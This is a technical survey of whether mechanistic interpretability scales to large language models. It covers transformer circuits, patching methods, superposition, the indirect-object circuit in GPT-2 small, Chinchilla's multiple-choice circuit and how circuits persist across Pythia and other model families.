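# Whether mechanistic interpretability scales to large language models, and how far it reveals what they represent

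## What circuits and features are, and what "scaling" means

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Developers design the process that trains a network, but not the steps the trained network takes to produce an output, and they almost never know what those steps are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test it. The paper defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve a practical goal, such as controlling it.

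A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents. The first detailed accounts of circuits in language models came from small models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Two questions from that study are still open: whether the methods work on large models, and whether finding the parts that matter reveals what they represent.

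### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2, Chinchilla and most other large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of the transformer that later circuit studies build on. At each token position, the network keeps a vector (a list of numbers), which starts as an embedding that represents the token. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but layers communicate only through it.

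Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, called the MLP. Attention consists of several heads, which move information between token positions. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, and softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what information the head passes on. Researchers say a head "attends to" a word when the weight on that word's position is high.

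The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, puts the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. An "activation" is any number the network computes along the way.

Because components only ever add to the stream, the final vector is a sum, and the logits are very nearly one too. Let e be the embedding at the last position, h the output of an attention head and m the output of an MLP. Then

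logits = W_U · (e + sum of all h + sum of all m) / σ

Here W_U, the unembedding matrix, converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and σ is a normalisation factor, the root mean square of the final vector's entries. The formula folds the normalisation's learned weights into W_U. Because σ depends on all the components together, their shares are not fully independent. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds σ at the value it took on the actual run, so a head's share of the logits is W_U · h / σ and the shares add up exactly. This approximation is least accurate for experiments that remove components in the last few layers, because those layers contribute most of σ.

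Additivity also explains why circuit studies usually report a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. A component that adds one unit to this difference does so regardless of what the other components contribute. By contrast, a two-unit rise in a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

### Removing a part, or swapping its activation

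A component's share of the logits doesn't include its effects through later components. Researchers measure those effects by intervening on the model as it runs. One such intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Mean ablation is usually better because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the output's usual level.

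Activation patching is more selective. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted the underlying idea from causal statistics to study gender bias in language models, and traced the bias to a small part of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and records how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the difference between the landmarks matters. It does not show where the model processes what the prompts share, such as being in English. Patching from an Italian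 version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the language matters instead.

The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, to test whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Suppose a component responds only when two earlier components both supply the right signal. Noising either of the two breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If one signal is enough, denoising either component restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it, because the other still supplies the signal.

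Patching can also measure either a component's total effect or only its direct effect. Take three nodes:

```
A ------------> B
 \             ^
  \           /
   +--> C ---+
```

Let B = 2A + C and C = 3A. Raising A by one raises B by five, which is the total effect. Two of those five units come directly from A, which is the direct effect, and the other three come through C. To measure the total effect, the experimenter changes A and recomputes everything after it. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes only the value that B receives from A and leaves C as it was. This is easy in a transformer because B's input is a sum, so the experimenter can subtract A's old output and add the new one. If C = −A instead, the direct effect is still two, but the total effect is only one because C cancels part of A's direct effect, and something like this happens in real models.

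### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out the example that most later studies use as their reference. They studied GPT-2 small, which has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next token is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple rule would produce this result: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

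Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which isolates a component's direct effects by changing only what it sends along chosen routes. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with the contribution it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and recorded the change in the logit difference. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of these, which they called name mover heads, supported the right answer. The three heads attended mostly to "Mary" and appeared to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers put the vectors of various names through each head's value and output matrices. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, pushed towards the wrong answer,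 perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the name movers' queries. They found four heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so they were named S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. Wang and colleagues then traced the inputs to the S-inhibition heads and found two kinds of heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly, using previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the next position.

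When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They identified eight of these backup name movers and guessed that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family trained without it. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one increased its contribution and made up for part of the missing effect. An ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant.

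The finished circuit has 26 heads. With all the other heads mean-ablated, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference, a measure called faithfulness. It did worse on a stricter test, completeness, which compares the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. For some sets of heads the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs untouched, although the model cannot do the task without them.

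*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found more gaps by comparing this circuit and three from automated methods with the full model, prompt by prompt. Under mean ablation, the circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. Average scores hide this difference because the model makes so few errors. Restoring omitted heads at particular token positions, with 63 additions in all, raised the hand-made circuit's match on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% while barely lowering its match on correct answers. Much of what the circuit lacked was therefore in ordinary attention heads that the original search had missed.

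*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that noising and denoising scores differ by an interaction term, which measures how far a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The term is large for one name mover. Putting its clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting its activation in a clean run (noising) lowers the difference by only 0.294. On this task, the two methods' rankings of heads correlate at 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium, so which heads rank as important depends a good deal on the choice of experiment. Vaidvanathan and colleagues still regard the indirect-object circuit as the closest to ground truth in a realistic language model, largely because its discoverers searched by hand and knocked out whole groups of heads.

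### Features and the superposition hypothesis

Heads and neurons are units of the architecture, but a network need not represent information in those units. Much of the field takes features to be directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out this view in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their account, each feature has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors of the features present, each scaled by its strength. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The definition of a feature is less clear. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any, and Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition in 2025.

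Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. A high activation in a polysemantic neuron does not show which of these things is present, so a label that names only one will often mislead. Attention heads can be polysemantic too.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature also looks like weak activity in other features. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because few are then active together and the network's nonlinear functions can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had to compress five artificial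 features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active, but stored more than two, with some interference, when they were sparse.

The demonstration used small networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, as the research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two features might be at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though there is a dimension for each. The network might also represent features nonlinearly, or compose its representations without separate features at all. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful,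 and work that reads individual neurons directly has since given some reason to doubt it.

### What "scales" and "semantic" can mean

"Scaling" can mean that the tools of mechanistic interpretability run on a large model at all. Some do so easily. For example, one run of a model of any size gives every component's direct contribution to the logits. Patching is harder because it needs a separate run for each component, and Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists the computation this requires among the main barriers for the largest models, although faster approximations to patching exist.

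A tool that runs may still return an explanation that is too large to be useful or that leaves out much of the model's behaviour. Making an explanation smaller tends to make it less faithful. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on a narrow task, indirect-object identification, in a small model. The circuit that best reproduced the model's errors had 6,498 connections, yet it still missed more than half of those errors under mean ablation. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) suggests that the link between any single head and the output may become more diffuse in larger models, which would make compact explanations harder to find.

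Whether a circuit found in a small model also appears in a large one is a separate question. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and found that some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to the two names. Even heads with similar attention patterns may not play the same role in different models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports tests of the same task in three models of about a billion parameters. In one model, ablating the heads that attend as name movers do improved accuracy by seven percentage points. In another, ablating the top five such heads reduced accuracy by 18 points, compared with 0.6 for random heads in the same layers.

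Scaling also depends on how much labour a method takes. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only by ablating groups of heads they already had reason to suspect, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that large models and complex behaviours take far more time and resources to analyse, especially when the behaviour spans many generated tokens. A method could pass every other test and still take too much work to use on more than a few behaviours.

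The word "semantic" needs similar care, because most patching results show only which components matter. Lieberum and colleagues complained that earlier circuit work paid too little attention to what information flows between components, which one would need to know to predict a circuit's behaviour on new kinds of input. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object study partly addressed this. They patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations that carried altered information about the position of the first "John". This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using a different name in the same position reduced it by less than 8% as much. These heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name first appeared, and very little about which name it was.

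Neither kind of result shows that the model understands who receives the drink, which is a much stronger claim. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. That fits a rule about repeated names better than an understanding of the scene, although the model still got most of the prompts right.

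Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a related distinction in 2026 between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithms. Variables are pieces of information the model stores along the way, such as the position of the first "John". An algorithm is how the model computes and uses them, in this case the chain from duplicate token heads through S-inhibition heads to name movers. Methods that extract features mostly identify variables, while circuit analysis is used to find algorithms. A complete list of the concepts active at some point inside a model would not show how earlier layers computed them.

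## The first test on a large model: multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their study of Chinchilla in July 2023. They first used standard methods to successfully locate the components that produce the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They then tried to find out what the most interesting of those components represent, and reported "mixed results".

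### A skill missing from the smaller models

The questions came from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of about 16,000 questions on 57 topics, from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gives a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (". The open bracket makes a bare letter the natural next token. Without it, Chinchilla would spread its probability over several nearly identical versions of the letter.

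Answering takes two steps. The model has to determine which option is right and then produce the letter that stands beside it. To separate the two, Lieberum and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla by the answer letter and again by the text of the answer, with five worked examples in each prompt:

| Model size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
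| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Chance is 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model evidently has some of the knowledge but cannot use it to pick the right letter. A second test required no knowledge. It gave a word fragment, such as "concent", and asked which option matched it, with the same fragment listed among the options. Again, only the largest model beat chance. The two smaller models' losses matched an even spread of probability over the four letters, so they had learned to answer with A, B, C or D but not how to choose among them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) also reports that the 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla and Gopher, another language model, scored near 25% in all four of the benchmark's subject groups.

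This made choosing the letter a good test for circuit analysis. The task is algorithmic, like those on which the methods had already succeeded, and nobody could have studied it in a smaller Chinchilla model. The team did not study the other step, in which the model retrieves the facts, and used six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well.

Answering multiple-choice questions does not require 70 billion parameters, however. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because such questions are rare in the training text, and later results support this. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes questions that contain their own answer, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" Qwen-2.5, with half a billion parameters, got every one right. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024),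 the seven-billion-parameter model Olmo went from near chance to near 100% accuracy on similar questions between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The Chinchilla study is therefore stronger evidence that the methods run on a large model than that they can explain what only a large model can do.

### Locating the parts

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, which makes 5,200 components. For each of them, Lieberum and colleagues computed the direct contribution to the logits of the four letters:

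Δ = W_ABCD · f / σ

Here f is the component's output at the final token, W_ABCD is the part of the unembedding matrix that belongs to the tokens A, B, C and D, and σ is the normalisation factor, again held fixed. The result is four numbers, one per letter. The team then compared the correct letter with the average:

net direct effect = Δ_correct − (Δ_A + Δ_B + Δ_C + Δ_D) / 4

Lieberum and colleagues subtract the average because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Suppose a component adds 3 to the correct letter's logit and 1 to each of the others. The average is 1.5, so its net effect is also 1.5. A component that adds 2 to all four letters has a net effect of zero, although it may help make the model answer with a letter at all. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would have given such components a positive score. The researchers found several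 of them in early exploration but set them aside because they wanted to know how Chinchilla chooses between the letters.

Averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had moderately large effects and a long tail had small ones. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect. (The sum omits components that push against the right letter.)

Later components can cancel a component's direct effect. Lieberum and colleagues therefore patched each of the 45 components separately, using activations from a question with a different answer, and measured the total effect. Direct and total effects agreed only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the team could not explain satisfactorily. On questions where B was correct, almost all of the 45 had a negative total effect, and the team could not explain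 that either. Effects also varied widely from prompt to prompt. The team decided not to use total effects to prune the list, so it may include components whose contribution later layers cancel.

Patching all 45 components together gave a clearer result. The team ran Chinchilla on one question, inserted the 45 components' outputs from a run on a second question, and scored the output against the second question's answer. This recovered most of the accuracy and most of the loss, the negative log probability of the right letter. But earlier layers in the second run had already worked out the answer before these components acted, so the patch copied the result of that work. Lieberum and colleagues therefore describe this kind of patching as finding a cross-section of the circuit. The information passes through these components on its way to the output, but most of the earlier computation remains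 unexplained.

### Correct letter heads and content gatherers

To see what the 32 heads do, the team looked at where each one attends from the final token. They weighted the attention by the length of the value vector at each position, since attention to a position with a tiny value vector moves hardly any information. Most of the heads fell into four groups, without sharp boundaries:

- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right answer.
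- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Amplification heads come late in the network and attend to the last few tokens. The team guessed that they strengthen information that is already there.

Most letter heads cannot solve the task alone, because their attention hardly changes with the answer. Most MLPs are specialised too, contributing strongly when one or two particular letters are correct and otherwise contributing little or even doing harm. Chinchilla's good score therefore comes partly from components that each handle only some of the cases.

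Correct letter heads are the ones that could carry out a general rule. One of them, head 62 in layer 40 (L40 H62), has the largest direct effect of any head. Correct letter heads attend to the option labels themselves. The model could instead have copied each label onto the text of its option and then attended to the right text, much as induction heads work. A label comes before its option, and information in Chinchilla flows only forwards, so the position of label B cannot encode whether option B is right. Most likely, the model settles on an option elsewhere and these heads look up its letter.

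There is a loophole, because a label's position can hold information about the options before it. A head could ignore every label after the right answer and, among the rest, attend most to the label with the most wrong answers before it. If C is right, the head ignores D. A has no wrong answers before it, B has one and C has two, so the head picks C. Lieberum and colleagues thought one head, L30 H45, might do something like this.

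To find what sets the queries of the other correct letter heads, the team used path patching, which most clearly identified L24 H18. This head has a small direct effect on the logits but a very large total effect. It attends from the final token to the last tokens of the right option's text, and its output directs the attention of the correct letter heads towards the matching label. Two more heads, L19 H51 and L26 H20, behave similarly, and the team named the group content gatherers. They sometimes split their attention between options, perhaps because the model is uncertain. A diffuse set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, writes each letter's identity at the label's position, whichever answer is right.

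In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found the same order of events in two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from an activation. The probes could read the position of the winning option soon after the last option ended, but could read its letter only later, close to the answer. But patching the directions that the probes used had a negligible effect at the end of the options and a strong effect only at the final token. The probe results therefore don't show that the early signal controls the answer.

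Lieberum and colleagues did not establish how the content gatherers recognise the right text. They speculated that the query is a compressed form of the question, which the head matches against a summary of each option. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how misleading passages change a model's answer, examines a similar step in four open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. It describes heads that attend from the final token to the end of an option and copy which option it is. A single direction in the option's representation largely determines how much attention the option gets, and when Sun and colleagues increased an option's value along this direction, the models chose that option more often. They consider these heads closer to content gatherers than to correct letter heads. Nobody has shown that Chinchilla's content gatherers use such a direction.

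### Compressing queries and keys to three dimensions

A correct letter head finds the right label by matching its query with the keys, and the second half of the study asks what these vectors represent. From 1,024 prompts, the team collected the queries at the final token and the keys at the four labels, and split each vector into the mean over the dataset and the deviation from it:

q = q_mean + q_dev

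k = k_mean + k_dev

The dot product then has four terms:

q · k = q_mean · k_mean + q_dev · k_mean + q_mean · k_dev + q_dev · k_dev

The two terms with k_mean are the same for all four labels, so they cannot favour one over another. Since q_mean never changes, the third term could pick out the right label only if the keys encoded which label was right. The team measured this term and found that it carried no significant information about the answer. That leaves the last term, which measures how well the two deviations match.

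The team next applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and ranks them. In every correct letter head, the first three directions captured roughly 65 to 80% of the variance in the queries and keys. When the team discarded everything outside these three directions, the heads' direct effects barely changed on the multiple-choice questions, and patching in the resulting attention pattern gave the same loss as patching in the original one.

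In these three dimensions, the keys of L40 H62 form four compact clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each letter. The queries point towards the cluster of the right letter but are more scattered, which the team attributed to the model's uncertainty about the answer. But in every correct letter head, the average directions for at least two of the letters overlap considerably.

Four points always fit into three dimensions, so three would suffice for any keys that differed only by label. The finding that three suffice here still shows that the heads need little information beyond which of the four labels is which. It doesn't show whether they distinguish B from the others as the letter B or as the second item.

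### Testing the label "Nth item in a list"

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". They couldn't test this with ordinary prompts, because B is always the second option. So they altered the prompts and checked whether attention computed from the same three dimensions still went to the correct label.

Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the introductory sentence. Replacing A to D with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, did make a significant difference, and the three-dimensional attention then recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The directions therefore generalise partly to other letters and are partly specific to A, B, C and D.

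Numbers were a poor test because the team had to reword the prompt to suit the way Chinchilla splits text into tokens, and the model did the task badly even without any intervention. The correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. An informal look suggested that the information at the number positions was intact but that the heads barely attended to it. This shows a limit on when the heads work, but reveals little about what they represent when they do.

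The geometry helps explain the partial result for letters. Keys and queries from the altered prompts mostly point in about the same directions as the originals, but lie closer to the mean. With random letters, the signal for "second item" is therefore similar but weaker. It might combine list position with letter identity, or it might be a pure list-position feature that is strong for A to D and weak for sequences the model rarely saw in training. The experiments do not show which. They do largely rule out a third possibility, that the vectors encode a label's distance from the start of the prompt, because the attention transferred between paired prompts of different lengths.

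There may be no single correct label. In a discussion under Nanda's online summary of the study, a member of the team suggested that a model can use "nth item in the list", "labelled A" and "has two incorrect answers before it" together, because all of them help. If the second option in the training text is always B, training does not push the model to separate the letter from the position.

Mueller and colleagues later devised a sharper test. They patched activations between prompts that differed in both the position of the right answer and the letters used as labels. For example, the right answer might be second in the prompt being run and fourth in the prompt that supplies the activation. The model should then output the fourth letter of its own list if the patched directions encode position, or the right answer's letter from the other prompt if they encode the letter. On school science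 questions, patching the directions for position in the best layer produced the predicted letter 88% of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B. These models therefore seem to represent position largely separately from the letter. However, Mueller and colleagues trained the directions to produce this outcome. Lieberum and colleagues avoided such training because it can overfit to the hypothesis, and accepted that singular value decomposition might miss directions that matter.

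Other models look more like Chinchilla. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B options labelled with random letters. Both models favoured A to D in their middle layers, although those letters were not in the prompt, and switched to the right letters only in late layers. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, the representations at the label positions changed substantially in Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the model mixes position with letter identity. The representations in Llama-3.2-3B depended more on the order of the list. How well the description "Nth item" fits seems to vary between models.

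### Writing a head as code

Lieberum and colleagues also tried to write a short program that describes what a correct-letter head does. The program reads an item number at each position (the keys) and the number of the correct item at the final token (the query). It finds the position where the two match best, looks up which token is there (the values), and raises that token's logit.

The team acknowledged that the program is ordinary attention with the keys renamed `item_nums`, the query `correct_item_num` and the values `token_identities`. The explanation lies entirely in these names, which are only approximately right. `item_nums` implies that the second item gets the same number whether the labels are ABCD, VXYZ or 1234, but the vector keeps only roughly the same direction, and it is shorter for random letters and shorter still for numbers. Taken literally, the program would also work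 on a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, which no measurement supports. `token_identities` has a similar problem, because the three value directions that the team found for A to D performed poorly with other labels.

The team concluded that code may be good enough to describe roughly how a whole circuit works. Predicting what a head does with unusual inputs probably requires the linear algebra itself. Because the task is so simple, this result is sobering for the larger aim of turning networks into readable programs.

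### Limits, and whether size was the problem

The circuit does not explain how Chinchilla arrives at the correct answer to a question about sociology, and the researchers called their work on the content gatherers preliminary. They treated each MLP as a single unit, which hides what the neurons inside it do. Patching can also mislead when later components compensate for a change, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, and the researchers suspected that this caused some of their confusing results. The findings strictly apply only to the kind of prompt they tested, although largely the same components appeared on the word-fragment questions. Outside researchers cannot easily check the findings because Chinchilla is not public.

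The work was also slow, though it covered only half of one narrow task. Nanda, a co-author, called it a "many month manual slog" and said the infrastructure was a massive pain. Lieberum and colleagues asked for more automation, provided that it keeps explanations faithful and complete.

Nanda nevertheless concluded that the techniques had basically continued to work at scale and that nothing fundamental had broken. He guessed that features are messy in models of every size. If so, researchers can study the mess in small models, where experiments give results much faster. The Chinchilla experiments could not test this guess, because the smaller versions cannot do the task. But the guess fits the mixing of letter and position in Qwen3-8B, which is about a ninth of Chinchilla's size.

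## Which circuits reappear in larger models

Most detailed circuit work uses small models, so its value for larger ones depends on how much carries over. Three things might carry over: the kinds of component, such as attention heads that copy names; the algorithm, meaning what information those components pass to one another and in what order; and about how many components a task needs. One can carry over without the others; for example, a larger model can run the same algorithm with many more heads. The evidence is strong for a few kinds of component, mixed for algorithms, and mostly against the number of components staying the same.

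### Induction heads

The component that researchers have found most widely is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Suppose the name "Marta Kowalski" occurs in a text, "Marta" occurs again later, and each name is one token. The usual mechanism has four steps:

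1. At "Kowalski", a previous token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "Marta".
2. At the second "Marta", the induction head computes a query from the current token.
3. This query matches the key at "Kowalski", because the induction head computes that key from what the previous token head recorded.
4. The induction head attends to "Kowalski" and raises its logit as the next token.

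The mechanism needs two attention layers, so ordinary one-layer models do not develop it. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence that GPT-2 produces the same behaviour with a different algorithm. In this algorithm, an earlier head finds the first "Marta" and copies its position to the second one, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. In small models, ablations showed that the heads caused much of this ability. The team could not run complete ablations on the largest models, so the claim that induction heads account for most of the ability there is based on correlation. Other mechanisms that combine heads might form at the same time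 and contribute to it.

There is much stronger evidence that large models contain induction heads. The standard test gives a model the same random sequence of tokens twice and measures how much attention each head pays, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current one the first time. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports induction heads in OPT-66B, a model almost as large as Chinchilla. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B put at least 30% of their attention on the right token, and some put 98% there.

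Some induction heads do more than the definition requires. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences in which the same tokens recur in several orders, so the correct next token depends on the current order. In Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the correct next token, while those in earlier layers did not. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance, while the largest model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating equal numbers of other heads had little effect.

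Saanum and colleagues then ablated a single previous token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it lost almost all of its ability to pick the right one. The four steps above therefore leave out part of what this pair of heads does. The team found similar adaptive heads in four other models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

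### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, made the most direct test of whether an algorithm survives a change in size. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each, all trained on the same data. They measured task performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion. Besides indirect-object identification, there were three tasks:

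- Greater-than: continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- Gendered pronouns: continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".
- Subject-verb agreement: continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is".

For each checkpoint, the team used a fast approximation of patching to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

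Individual attention heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that behaviour while another head gained it. The model's performance remained stable.

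To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the indirect-object circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and devised a measurement for each of its three steps. For example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers and divided the effect by the effect of ablating the input from all earlier heads. A high ratio means that the step still runs through the expected heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

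The circuit in Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already appeared, hurt GPT-2 small's performance on this task but help Pythia's, because in Pythia they mostly lower the repeated name's logit.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for the pronoun task, 0.72 for the indirect-object and agreement tasks, and 0.9 for the greater-than task. These figures come from only a few model sizes, and circuit sizes sometimes fluctuated considerably during training.

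Any count of a circuit's parts is also somewhat arbitrary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits from repeated automated searches under five input conditions. In three Pythia models, 87 to 89% of the connections specific to one condition appeared in only one of three searches, while most of the connections shared by all conditions appeared in all three. The shared connections gave the correct token 72 to 107% of the probability that the full circuit gave it. Much of a circuit's apparent size may therefore come from connections that matter little.

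The Pythia results are good evidence that a simple algorithm can persist across a seventeenfold increase in model size. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, and almost all the models ended up performing them equally well. The results therefore provide little evidence about abilities that only large models have, where more than one algorithm may be possible.

### Models from different families

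Circuits are less consistent across models that differ in training data and design. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu grouped heads by attention pattern and ablated the groups on four tasks in Pythia 1B, Olmo 1B and OlmoE. On the indirect object task, accuracy fell most when Xu ablated the previous token heads in Pythia (by 82 percentage points), the S-inhibition heads in Olmo (by 32 points) and the name movers in OlmoE. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important group with a similar effect.

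This doesn't refute the Pythia results of Tigges and colleagues. When Xu ablated the name movers and S-inhibition heads in Pythia 1B together, the average logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name scored higher on average. The familiar late steps therefore matter in Pythia 1B too, even though ablating the name movers alone slightly helped. Xu's set-up may also be unusual, because in it GPT-2 small scored the right name higher on only 57% of prompts, compared with nearly all in Wang and colleagues' study.

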